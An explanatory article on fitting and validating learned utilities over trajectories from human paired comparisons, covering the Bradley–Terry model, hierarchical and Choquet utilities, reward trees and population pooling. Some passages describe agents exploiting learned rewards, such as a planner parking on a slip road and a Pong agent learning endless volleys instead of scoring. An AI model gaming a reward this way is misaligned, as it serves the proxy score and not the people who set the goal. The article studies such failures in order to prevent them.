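# Testing whether a learned utility over trajectories reflects what people say they prefer

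## What is a learned utility over trajectories, and what must be shown about it?

A learned utility over trajectories is a function that gives one number to a whole course of behaviour, such as a car's drive or a software agent's run through a task. Researchers fit the function to people's choices, so that the behaviour people prefer gets the higher number. The approach suits tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. A designer would have to express "well scrambled" in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula often rewards behaviour nobody wanted.

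A utility fitted to people's choices can stand in for those people when ranking drives that nobody has watched, and a computer can search for the drive with the highest score. Both uses assume that the scores agree with what people say they prefer. A developer who calls the model "validated" may have shown any of several kinds of agreement, some much weaker than others.

### From a drive to a number

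A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. For example, as a car joins a motorway from a slip road, a computer can record the state (the positions and speeds of the car and its neighbours) and the action (steering, accelerator and brake) ten times a second. A twelve-second merge then gives 120 state-action pairs. A segment is a shorter piece of a trajectory, such as two seconds from the middle of the merge. A feature is a quantity measured on the trajectory, such as the smallest gap to another vehicle.

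A reward is a score for one step, and the return is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory. Many applications discount this sum. In the notation of *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), the reward at step i is multiplied by γ^i, where γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 1 for hard braking lowers the return by 0.9 at the first step and by about 0.35 at the tenth, so two drives that differ only in when the car brakes hard get different returns. A reward function and a discount factor together rank all trajectories from the same starting state, as *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) sets out.

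The return is therefore one kind of utility. Drago, Mussi and Metelli, in *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, define utility more broadly, as any function from trajectories to numbers (or to several numbers at once, where people cannot compare some trajectories). This definition includes utilities that do not come from any set of step rewards.

A passenger who cares only about the smallest gap shows why. Suppose the drive has two steps, with a gap of 5 or 20 metres at each. The passenger likes (20, 20) best and is indifferent among (20, 5), (5, 20) and (5, 5), since the smallest gap in each is 5. If the sum of the step rewards matched these preferences, the second step would have to earn the same reward at either gap, because the passenger is indifferent between (5, 20) and (5, 5). The same would be true of the first step, because the passenger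 is indifferent between (20, 5) and (5, 5). But then (20, 20) would have the same return as (5, 5), even though the passenger prefers (20, 20).

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved the general result that some orderings of trajectories fit no Markov reward, meaning a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Their simplest example concerns policies, which are rules for choosing actions. If the state is just a square on a grid, no Markov reward can make the four policies that "always move the same direction" strictly better than all the others. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) covers other kinds of task, including risk-sensitive ones.

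How much this matters depends on what the state includes. If it includes the smallest gap so far, a single reward at the last step is enough to capture the passenger's preference. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes a similar repair, a simple way of constructing states that resolves one of the counterexamples from Abel and colleagues. Many systems still learn step rewards even when people judge whole drives, in part because step rewards make planning easier. Drago and colleagues point out that a computer can efficiently find the best policy for Markov rewards, while planning with an arbitrary utility over trajectories is intractable.

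A common compromise lies between the two. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), a software library for learning from comparisons, makes the utility a weighted sum of features and lets the designer define those features on the whole trajectory. The following invented example applies a model of roughly this sort to three merges. In A, the car brakes to let a lorry past and joins well behind it. In B, it merges gently, close ahead of the lorry. In C, it cuts in late and brakes hard.

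| Drive | Smallest gap (m) | Hardest braking (m/s²) | Safety | Comfort | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| B | 8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| C | 4 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Safety and comfort are attributes, which are intermediate scores built from features. Safety is the gap divided by ten, comfort is 2 minus half the braking, and the utility is the average of the two.

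### From answers to utilities

The evidence comes from paired comparisons, in which a person watches two drives and says which is better. This answer is a stated preference. In the Stanford course slides *Human Preference Models*, Koyejo contrasts stated preference with revealed preference, which a researcher infers from choices people make in ordinary life. Real choices can be more accurate, since people may respond badly to hypothetical cases. But real choices may not cover the cases of interest, such as the choice between A and C, which few people have ever faced.

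Christiano and colleagues found that people can give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. But each comparison provides little information. Bıyık and colleagues note that a choice between a car that speeds up at an intersection and one that slows down provides at most one bit.

People do not always answer alike, so a choice model must turn utilities into probabilities of answers. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

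P(A over B) = exp(U(A)) / (exp(U(A)) + exp(U(B)))

Equivalently, the log-odds of choosing A over B equal U(A) − U(B). Drive A's utility is 0.5 higher than drive B's, so the odds of choosing A are exp(0.5), or about 1.65 to 1, and the probability is 1.65/2.65, or about 62%. No difference gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

The formula uses only differences between utilities, so adding 10 to every utility does not change the predictions. Doubling every utility keeps the drives in the same order but raises the predicted share of people who choose A over B from 62% to 73%.

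Fitting runs the formula backwards. Suppose 100 people compare each pair once: 62 choose A over B, 69 choose B over C, and 79 choose A over C. Any proposed utilities give a probability for each answer. If the answers are independent, the product of these probabilities is the likelihood, the probability of the whole set of answers. Maximum likelihood picks the utilities that make it largest. Computers work with its logarithm, a sum with one term for each possible answer:

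log L = 62 log P(A over B) + 38 log P(B over A) + 69 log P(B over C) + 31 log P(C over B) + 79 log P(A over C) + 21 log P(C over A)

At the maximum, each drive's expected number of wins under the model equals its actual number, here 141 for A, 107 for B and 52 for C. To one decimal place, A's utility is then 0.5 above B's, and B's is 0.8 above C's, as in the table. When the utility depends on features, the computer adjusts the feature weights instead of the utilities, but it maximises the same quantity.

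For free-standing utilities, the log-likelihood has a single peak once the scale's arbitrary zero point is fixed, but that peak can lie at infinity. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) states the condition for a finite peak: however the options are split into two groups, some member of each group must have beaten some member of the other. If all 200 answers about C had gone against it, the likelihood would keep rising as C's utility fell, and there would be no finite estimate.

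*Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) analyses a real taste test of four variants of a product, with 372 comparisons. Bradley started with equal values for all four variants and improved them in rounds; about ten rounds are typically enough. The fitted model predicted that about 116 of 140 answers would favour the second variant over the first, and 112 did.

### Where the method comes from

The psychologist Louis Thurstone observed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) that the same observer, shown the same pair of handwriting specimens on different occasions, gives different answers. He assumed that the observer's impression of each specimen fluctuates around a typical value, and he inferred the distance between two typical values from how often one specimen beat the other. Thurstone used the normal distribution where Bradley–Terry uses the logistic, and in practice the two usually give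 very similar fits. According to Hamilton and colleagues, Ernst Zermelo had already described the Bradley–Terry model in 1928, for chess. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Bradley came to it through sensory testing, where tasters tire quickly and no instrument measures flavour.

Christiano and colleagues applied the model to deep reinforcement learning, in which an agent built on neural networks learns by trial and error to collect reward. Contractors compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long. A network assigned a reward to each step, and the undiscounted sum over the clip replaced U in the formula. The agent trained on those rewards while people compared clips of its latest behaviour. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since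 people still make mistakes when the difference is large. This assumption lowers the predicted probability for A and B only from 62% to 61%, but it prevents any predicted probability from exceeding 95%.

Most work in the field still follows this recipe closely, according to *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026). *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which also applies Bradley–Terry to clips, notes that comparisons do not determine the reward of each step, so this remains open even when the recipe works. People may also judge segments by something other than summed reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites evidence that regret predicts their answers better.

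### Five meanings of "validated"

A developer who has validated such a model may have shown that:

- the answers are steady, so that people asked again mostly answer the same way;
- some single utility fits the answers;
- this particular utility fits them, and orders the trajectories as people do;
- this utility predicts answers that played no part in the fitting;
- this utility stays right when a system searches for whatever scores highest.

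These are different claims, and evidence for one can leave the next wide open.

Suppose that, out of 100 people, 60 prefer A to B, 60 prefer B to C, and 60 prefer C to A, and that everyone gives the same answers a month later. The answers are stable, but no utility fits them, because U(A) would have to exceed U(B), U(B) exceed U(C), and U(C) exceed U(A). Each person can still have a consistent order, with the cycle appearing only when we pool the answers.

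Pooling can also hide a disagreement. Bradley gives a small example in which two tasters compared roast pork from hogs on three diets. Their pooled answers showed little sign that diet mattered. But one taster put the first diet far behind the other two, while the second taster put it first, so a utility fitted to their pooled answers describes neither of them.

Even if some utility fits people's answers well, the developer's may not. The utilities in the table fit the original answers (62, 69 and 79) well. A model that scored comfort alone would score B 0.6 higher than A and predict that 65% of people would choose B, but only 38 of the 100 did.

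The table's model fits the old answers but can still fail on new drives. For example, a new merge could have the same gap and braking as A, but with the car drifting over the lane marking. Neither feature measures the drift, so the model scores both drives 1.5 and predicts an even split, even if 90 people in 100 would choose A.

Optimisation requires more than a correct ranking of trajectories. Drago and colleagues prove this with an example of three trajectories and two policies. The first policy produces the best and the middle trajectory half the time each. The second produces the best 80% of the time and the worst 20%. If the trajectories have utilities of 4, 2 and 0, the first policy averages 3.0 and the second 3.2, so the second is better. If the worst trajectory's utility is −2 instead, the ranking of the trajectories is the same, but the second policy averages 2.8 and is now the worse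 of the two. A test of rank agreement cannot distinguish these two sets of utilities, but the proportions of answers can, provided that the Bradley–Terry model is right. People should then choose the middle trajectory over the worst 88% of the time under the first set and 98% under the second.

A search can also find behaviour outside the range that people have judged. Suppose the table's model predicts new answers well on ordinary merges, which all take about twelve seconds, so people have never had to judge a long wait. A planner that maximises the utility then finds drive D, in which the car brakes gently to a stop on the slip road and waits there until the motorway is empty. The smallest gap is 60 metres and the hardest braking is 1 m/s², which gives a safety score of 6.0, a comfort score of 1.5 and a utility of 3.75. The model predicts that about 90% of people would prefer D to A, but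 the drivers queuing behind the car would not.

Christiano and colleagues saw this happen with the video game Pong. When they trained the reward model only on comparisons gathered at the beginning, it captured part of the true reward, and the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score. This led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. They concluded that people need to keep comparing clips while the agent learns, because its behaviour moves away from the clips people have already judged.

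## How does a hierarchical model turn trajectory features into one utility?

A fuller model also measures progress and drifting over the lane marking, which the merge model did not. The letters A to D now stand for four new drives along a motorway. Every score runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

safety = 0.7 × gap + 0.3 × lane-keeping

utility = 4 × safety + 1 × comfort + 3 × progress

Comfort and progress each depend on a single feature, so that feature's score serves directly as the attribute.

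| Drive | Gap | Lane-keeping | Safety | Comfort | Progress | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, cautious | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5.30 |
| B, brisk | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 5.64 |
| C, tailgating | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.14 |
| D, parked | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 5.00 |

For drive A, safety is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.90, and utility is 4 × 0.90 + 0.8 + 3 × 0.3 = 5.30. The model ranks brisk driving first and parking last, but the differences are small. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that 58% of people would choose B over A, and only 65% would choose B over D, the car that never moves. Drive D has full marks for safety and comfort, and because utility is a weighted sum, these offset most of what it loses by not moving.

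### Weighted sums

The weights in such a model determine how much of one feature makes up for a loss in another. Going from trajectory A to trajectory B loses 0.24 of safety, which lowers utility by 0.96 at a weight of 4, and 0.2 of comfort, which lowers it by 0.2 at a weight of 1. It also gains 0.5 of progress, which raises utility by 1.5 at a weight of 3. The net gain in utility is 0.34.

The best drive therefore depends on the weights. Suppose safety keeps its weight of 4 and comfort its weight of 1, while the weight on progress varies. The parked car has the highest utility when that weight is below 2, the cautious drive when it is between 2 and 2.32, the brisk drive when it is between 2.32 and 5.5, and the tailgater when it is above 5.5. The weights also depend on the attributes' scales. If progress ran from 0 to 10, a weight of 0.3 would give the same utilities as before, so nobody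 can tell from the weights alone which attribute matters most.

When every level is a weighted sum, the whole model reduces to a single weighted sum. Substituting the formula for safety into the formula for utility gives 2.8 × gap + 1.2 × lane-keeping + comfort + 3 × progress, and nobody could distinguish this flat model from the two-level one by comparing whole drives. The safety score matters only if somebody uses it separately, for example by asking people which of two drives is safer, or if the model combines its attributes other than by adding them.

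Adding also assumes that each feature contributes independently of the others. If two drives make equal progress, the progress term adds the same amount to both, so the choice between them cannot depend on how much progress they make. This remains true if a curve replaces each weight, so that the first half of the gap scale counts for more than the second. *Robust stochastic sorting with interacting criteria hierarchically structured* (Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco, 2020) gives an example that no such sum can fit. A rating agency scores four government bonds out of 20 and sorts them into classes from AA (best) to B (worst).

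| Bond | Economy | Governance | Finance | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 9 | 5 | BB |
| 2 | 7 | 12 | 5 | B |
| 3 | 11 | 9 | 8 | A |
| 4 | 7 | 12 | 8 | AA |

Bonds 1 and 2 have the same finance score, and the agency prefers bond 1. In a weighted sum, 11 for economy and 9 for governance must then be worth more together than 7 and 12. Bonds 3 and 4 also have equal finance scores and differ in exactly the same way, but the agency prefers bond 4, so 11 and 9 must be worth less than 7 and 12. No weighted sum can fit both preferences. The same problem can arise with a passenger who wants the smoother of two drives when both are slow and the safer one when both are fast.

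### Priority orderings

Some people may refuse to trade at all. They look at safety first, and consider progress only when two drives are about equally safe. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design*, automate this kind of comparison in a method called HERON. An expert ranks the signals by importance. At each level a program compares two trajectories on one signal z, with a margin δ:

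- if z(first) > z(second) + δ, it prefers the first trajectory;
- if z(second) > z(first) + δ, it prefers the second;
- otherwise it moves down to the next signal.

The program discards a pair of trajectories if they differ by less than the margin on every signal. Bukharin and colleagues set each signal's margin to its standard deviation in the collected data. A neural network then learns a reward from the program's comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model. People supply only the ranking of the signals and don't compare any trajectories.

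With safety first and no margins, the order of the four drives is D, A, B, C. D, the parked car, wins because no amount of progress can make up for even 0.1 of safety. Margins make the rule less strict, but they can produce a cycle. With a margin of 0.3 for safety and 0.25 for progress, B beats A and A beats D on progress, because the safety differences are only 0.24 and 0.10. But D beats B on safety, where the difference is 0.34. No utility can reproduce these three answers, so the network cannot always learn the rule that produced its data. The best Bradley–Terry fit to the three answers gives A, B and D equal utilities.

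Bukharin and colleagues tried the method on simulated traffic lights at four junctions. They judged each controller by a formula from earlier work that combines six signals, including queue length, waiting time and the number of vehicles that get through. Controllers that learned from the priority ordering scored higher than those that learned from weighted sums, and even those trained on the formula itself. The researchers suggest that a sum can hide a large change in one signal. They add that a weighted sum is sensitive to scale. If rush hour doubles the traffic, the weight on queues in effect doubles, but which of two queues is longer stays the same. Because the controllers were judged by a formula, these training results cannot show whether a priority ordering matches what people say they prefer.

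### Letting attributes interact

The Choquet integral is a way of averaging that can give weight to combinations of attributes as well as to single ones. In its general form it needs a number for every group of attributes except the empty group and the full one. For n attributes that makes 2^n − 2 numbers, or 1,022 for ten attributes. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) recommends the two-additive version as a compromise between this and a weighted sum. It keeps only single attributes and pairs, which for ten attributes means 55 coefficients. As Arcidiacono and colleagues write it, the score is

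Ch(x) = Σ m_i x_i + Σ m_ij min(x_i, x_j)

where the first sum runs over attributes and the second over pairs. The coefficients add up to 1. A pair coefficient may be negative, but an improvement in one attribute must never lower the score, so m_i plus any selection of the pair coefficients that involve attribute i must be at least zero.

A positive pair coefficient rewards a drive for doing well on both attributes at once. For the driving example, one could write

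utility = 2 × safety + 1 × comfort + 1 × progress + 4 × min(safety, progress)

(Dividing by 8 makes the coefficients add up to 1.) The usual measure of an attribute's overall importance, the Shapley index, splits each pair coefficient equally between its two attributes. Here it gives safety 4, comfort 1 and progress 3, as in the weighted sum. But the utilities become 4.10 for A, 5.36 for B, 3.96 for C and 3.00 for D. The order is the same, but the parked car is now far behind because its perfect safety adds little utility without progress. The predicted share of people who choose B over D rises from 65% to 91%.

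A negative coefficient treats two attributes as partly redundant, and this is enough to fit the bonds. The score 0.4 × economy + 0.5 × governance + 0.3 × finance − 0.2 × min(economy, finance) gives 9.4, 9.3, 9.7 and 9.8, which matches the agency's order. Since the smaller of two numbers equals their sum minus the larger, the score can also be written as 0.2 × economy + 0.5 × governance + 0.1 × finance + 0.2 × max(economy, finance), which makes it clearer that the better of economy and finance counts extra. *BACQ* (Barbaresco, Nowak and colleagues, 2024), a project for rating quantum computers, uses both min and max terms and places an aggregation function at each node of a tree of criteria.

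A hierarchical Choquet model can also give a score for one branch. Arcidiacono and colleagues set every feature outside the branch to zero, calculate the total, and divide it by the branch's weight. For safety in the original driving model, this gives drive A 3.6 / 4 = 0.9, its safety score in the table.

This flexibility requires comparable scores and makes fitting harder. The term min(safety, progress) compares the two scores directly, so 0.6 for safety has to mean the same level of quality as 0.6 for progress. A weighted sum does not need this. According to *Choquet integral in decision analysis* (2016), learning a separate curve for each criterion in an additive model is a linear programme, which computers solve reliably. Learning the curves together with the Choquet coefficients is a non-convex problem, so a search can settle on a solution that is not the best. Neural networks are one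 way to attempt it. *CHOQOLATE* (2026), which trains Choquet layers to make predictions from concepts found in images, cites networks from 2020 that cover exactly the hierarchical two-additive models, provided someone fixes the hierarchy beforehand.

### Reward trees

A tree replaces the formula with a series of yes-or-no tests. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) learned such trees from comparisons of simulated flights. Each step of a flight goes through tests, such as whether the altitude is below 50, until it reaches a leaf with a fixed reward. The flight's utility is the sum of the rewards for all its steps. The levels of this hierarchy are successive tests, and it doesn't need a score for safety or comfort.

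The learning has four stages:

1. The computer fits a Bradley–Terry utility to each flight as a whole.
2. It spreads that utility evenly over the flight's steps, and gives each leaf the average for the steps that fall into it.
3. It adds tests one at a time, each time choosing the test that most reduces the number of wrongly predicted comparisons.
4. It removes tests again, to find a smaller tree that still predicts well.

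As an example of the second stage, suppose a leaf for "gap below 10 metres" contains three steps from a drive worth 2 per step and one step from a drive worth 0.5 per step. Its reward is the average over the four steps, (3 × 2 + 0.5) / 4 = 1.625. This reward is high because most of the steps came from a good drive, whether or not the short gap made that drive good.

Bewley and colleagues compared trees with neural networks on three tasks, using 1,000 comparisons for each. A formula answered the comparisons, so the researchers knew the true reward. They measured how much performance an agent lost by using the learned reward, on a scale where 0 means as good as an agent with the true reward and 1 means as bad as acting at random. The median loss with trees was 0.12 for following another jet, 0.04 for chasing one and 0.05 for landing. With neural networks it was 0.00, −0.03 and 0.01. (A negative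 loss means that the learned reward worked better than the true one.)

The tree performs worse, but a person can read it. The best tree for the chase had 17 leaves. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) gives the true formula for this task, which penalises poor line of sight, rolling and any departure from a distance of 20, and subtracts 100 whenever the altitude is below 50. The tree captured the altitude limit but not the ideal distance, since the shortest distance in any of its tests was 43.3. One leaf also rewarded being more than 73 away, which made no sense for a chase. The researchers traced this to a single step in the eighth-best flight, where the second stage had credited the flight's good result to a bad moment.

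### Rules for single features

People often simplify what they see before they choose. When researchers interviewed people about who should receive a donated kidney, some of them reduced the number of a patient's dependents to whether the patient had any. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, build models around this habit. An editing rule h_i first transforms each feature, and a fixed rule then combines the results. With Bradley–Terry as the fixed rule, the utility of an option x is the sum of its edited features:

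U(x) = Σ h_i(x_i)

If each editing rule is a straight line, the utility is a weighted sum. But a rule can also be a curve or a step. For example, if a passenger cares only whether the gap is at least 0.5, we replace the gap score with 1 if it is and 0 if it is not. The utilities of the four drives then become 5.58, 6.76, 4.58 and 5.00, and tailgating drops below parking.

Cousins and colleagues derive the formula's additive form from four conditions on choices. The order in which options are presented must not matter. The probabilities of choosing x over y and y over z must determine the probability of choosing x over z. For any option and any probability between 0 and 1, there must be another option against which the first is chosen with that probability. Finally, the effect of changing two features together must follow from the effects of changing each alone. This last condition is a form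 of independence. They do not assume that it always holds, and they also offer a weaker version in which the value of one feature can determine how a person edits the others.

The researchers tested the models on hypothetical kidney choices made by 15 people in one study and 40 in another. They fitted a separate model to 70% of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. Average accuracy was 90% in both studies, compared with 90% and 89% for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum. The new models had a clearer advantage on simulated people programmed to use such shortcuts, where they reached 89% and logistic regression reached 85%.

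For real people, then, the gain was mostly in the patterns the models showed. The researchers describe one participant for whom having one dependent instead of none counted much more than having two instead of one, and extra years of life mattered only when the patient had no dependents. The weighted sum showed neither pattern. This is weak evidence that the participant thinks this way, because the new model predicted their answers with 78% accuracy and the weighted sum with 76%, and both figures varied by four or five points between random splits of the data. Cousins and colleagues say that user studies still need to check how well people understand and trust such models.

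### Learning the attributes first and the weights second

In the driving example, somebody chose the weights for safety, 0.7 and 0.3, by hand. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) learn both levels from data in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their attributes are values such as efficiency and sustainability. They assume that people in a society agree on what each value means but weight the values differently.

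They illustrate this with two routes. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the city route has a utility of 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway has a utility of −5.4. This driver takes the motorway, even though the city route scores better on efficiency.

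The method assumes that a trajectory's score on each value is the sum of a reward over its steps, that a person's utility is a weighted sum of these scores with no negative weights, and that people act to maximise that utility, using anything else only to break ties. The first two assumptions make planning easier because a weighted sum of the totals equals the total of the weighted step rewards. The Choquet integral's min term lacks this property. For example, a drive might have two steps, one with a safety reward of 1 and a progress reward of 0, and the other with a safety reward of 0 and a progress reward of 1. The smaller of the two totals is 1, but the smaller reward at each step is 0, so adding those up gives 0.

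**Step one** is to learn a reward for each value. The data are pairs of trajectories, and each pair has a number between 0 and 1 for how much better the first trajectory is on that value. The number is calculated with the Bradley–Terry formula, using the trajectories' true scores on the value instead of their utilities. It represents the strength of a preference, not the chance of an answer. Training adjusts a neural network's rewards until the preference strengths calculated from them match the data.

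The strengths are necessary because the attribute scores are added together, so their scales matter. Doubling every safety score in the driving example wouldn't change any answer to "which drive is safer?", but it would change the utilities to 8.90, 8.28, 6.78 and 9.00, and the parked car would rank first. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that strengths prevent this under ideal conditions. If the network can represent the true reward and fits the data as well as possible, and if a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories, the learned scores differ from the true ones only by a constant. For a reward that is linear in p features, p + 1 well-chosen trajectories can be enough.

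Few people could state the strength of their preferences directly, so the researchers suggest asking for ratings and converting them. For example, if one trajectory is rated 4 and another 3, the strength of the preference for the first is 0.73.

**Step two** uses inverse reinforcement learning to estimate, from each agent's behaviour, how much the agent cares about each value. The computer starts with a guess at the weights and calculates how often an agent with those weights would take each action in each state. It then adjusts the weights to bring these counts closer to the real agent's, and repeats. Because the weights come from what agents do rather than what they say, the method as a whole does not test stated preferences.

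Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In the first, a firefighter in a burning high-rise balances professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving as many lives as possible). This simulation has 1,200 states, and the researchers used 10,000 pairs of trajectories to learn each value. The second, Roadworld, uses 714 segments of Shanghai's road network. Drivers choose routes according to sustainability, comfort and efficiency, and the researchers used 7,000 pairs to learn each value.

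To check the first step separately, the researchers combined the learned rewards with the true weights and asked how often the result ordered 1,000 random pairs correctly. It did so for 98.7% to 99.5% of pairs with the firefighters, depending on the weights, and for all of them in Roadworld. With learned weights as well, some of the results were:

| Simulation | True weights | Learned weights | Pairs ordered correctly |
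|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.201, 0.800 | 99.5% |
| Firefighters | 1, 0 | 1.000, 0.002 | 99.4% |
| Roadworld | 0.33, 0.67, 0 | 0.286, 0.667, 0.047 | 99.6% |
| Roadworld | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| Roadworld | 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |

The weights follow the order in which the text names the values. The last driver does not care about sustainability, but the learned weights give it 15%. This happens because sustainability depends on fuel and efficiency depends on time, and on this network roads that save fuel also tend to save time, so shifting weight between the two values has little effect on which route is best. The learned weights led to the same routes as the true ones, apart from ties. The mistake appeared only in random pairs, which include routes that no sensible driver would take. The learned utility put one in twenty of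 those pairs in the wrong order.

These weights would give a wrong description of the driver's values, even though the predicted routes were right. Both tests also used artificial agents that satisfied the method's assumptions. In the second step, the researchers calculated the action counts from the agents' true policies, which nobody could do with a human driver. They say experiments with real data on sequential decisions have yet to be done.

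### Levels of people

Statisticians also call a model "hierarchical" when its levels are individual people and the population. Each person has their own weights, which the model treats as draws from a distribution over the population.

Suppose that everyone gives safety a weight of 4 and comfort a weight of 1, but that the weight on progress varies between people, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. Maria has answered a few comparisons, and her answers alone suggest a weight of 6, with a standard error of 2. There are three ways to use this information. Complete pooling ignores Maria's individuality and gives her 3. No pooling takes her answers at face value and gives her 6. Partial pooling combines the two numbers, each in proportion to its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard error or standard deviation. If both distributions are normal, the result is

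(6 × 1/4 + 3 × 1) / (1/4 + 1) = 4.5 / 1.25 = 3.6

The choice of weight affects which drive the model recommends. With a weight of 6, Maria's utility is 8.14 for tailgating and 8.04 for brisk driving, so the model would recommend tailgating based on a few uncertain answers. With a weight of 3.6, brisk driving leads by 6.12 to 5.74. If she answered 64 times as many questions and the estimate stayed at 6, its standard error would fall to about 0.25. Partial pooling would then give her a weight of 5.8, and the model would rank tailgating first. For someone who has answered no questions, partial pooling gives the population mean.

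In practice, the model also has to estimate the population's mean and spread from people's answers. Partial pooling works badly if the assumed distribution has the wrong shape. If half the population had a weight of 1 and the other half a weight of 5, the model would pull everyone's estimated weight towards 3, even though nobody has that weight.

Complete pooling has a further problem when some people supply more data than others. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, assume that each person's reward consists of a personal part and a shared penalty for unsafe actions. They prove that if the penalty is large enough, a single model fitted to unlimited comparisons ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one. But they also prove that once one group supplies a large enough share of the data, the model's whole ranking matches that group's. For four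 trajectories, any share above three quarters is enough. In a simulated running task, most users preferred standing still to running, and they supplied ten times as much data as the others. The learned reward still favoured safe behaviour, but it overvalued what the majority wanted.

Sorting people into groups is a middle option. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) learns one shared meaning for each value and several sets of weights, then assigns each person to one set. It uses stated comparisons and measures the "coherence" of a shared meaning by how well it matches what people say about that value, where 1 means it matches every answer. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the idea to trajectories. Grouping would suit the divided population above because it could keep the weights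 of 1 and 5 separate.

Even one person may need more than one set of weights. In *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, Basu, Bıyık and colleagues describe a driver who slows down to let another car cut in, becomes frustrated, and refuses to give way the next time. A model with fixed weights would treat the second choice as noise. Their model has a set of weights for each mood and a rule for how events on the road change the mood. To learn it, they ask for comparisons in sequence, each continuing from the drive the person has just chosen. In simulations where preferences changed this way, the method could learn the changes.

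### What levels gain, and what they risk

A hierarchical model can need less data than a flat one when people share its lower levels. Suppose there are 100 people and 20 features, of which ten belong to safety, five to comfort and five to progress. A flat weighted sum needs 20 weights per person, or 2,000 in all. If everyone agrees on how the features make up the attributes, the shared level needs only 17 weights, because the weights within each attribute add up to 1 and the last one follows from the others. Each person then needs three more weights, one for each attribute, which brings the total to 317. The saving depends entirely on that agreement. If some people mean "a long gap" by safety and others mean "no sudden moves", the model gives them all the same wrong attribute, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues name as a limitation of their method.

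The levels of a hierarchical model also let people check it in parts. Someone can judge whether the safety score ranks the tailgater below the brisk driver even if they can't judge whether 5.64 is a sensible utility.

The upper levels of a hierarchical model receive only the information about a drive that the lower levels pass on, so anything the lower levels omit is lost. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues measured how missing features affect accuracy in a driving simulator. They started with a weighted sum of four features that engineers had written by hand: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions. They then used a neural network to learn one more feature from each driver's own comparisons. Accuracy on 75 test comparisons improved by between 2% and 21% for 14 of the 15 licensed drivers. The exception was the driver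 whose preferences the original features had already predicted best. For the other 14, the original features lacked information that changing their weights could not recover.

A wrong formula at a lower level of the hierarchy can do as much harm as a missing feature. If the driving model learns its safety weights the wrong way round, as 0.3 for gap and 0.7 for lane-keeping, the tailgater, who stays neatly in lane, gets a safety score of 0.69 instead of 0.41. Its utility rises to 6.26, above the brisk drive's 5.96. Adjusting the weight on safety cannot put the brisk drive back on top, because it beats the tailgater only when that weight is above 10, and the parked car beats it once the weight passes 7.7.

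With these four drives, asking people which are safer would not expose the mistake either, because the correct formula and the reversed one both rank them D, A, B, C for safety. The gaps between the drives differ, though. The brisk drive is safer than the tailgater by 0.25 under the correct formula and by 0.05 under the reversed one, so somebody would have to ask how much safer it is to notice the mistake.

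## Are people's stated preferences steady enough to serve as the standard?

Testing a learned utility means comparing its scores with people's stated preferences. When the two disagree, the model may be wrong, but the person may have misread the question, picked whichever trajectory was shown first, or had no firm view. A well-designed comparison study helps separate these explanations and can measure how often people contradict themselves.

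### Building a comparison study

Researchers first have to choose which pairs of drives to show people. One sound way to choose pairs for a test is to draw them at random from the drives the utility will have to score, without looking at the model's predictions, and to leave those pairs out of the fitting.

People tire of answering questions, so many existing data sets contain pairs that researchers chose because the answers should teach them the most about a person's utility. *Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) searches through possible sequences of future questions for those that should most reduce the uncertainty about that utility. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule. It keeps a range of plausible weights, averages the predicted probability of each answer over that range, and selects the pairs whose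 average is closest to 50%.

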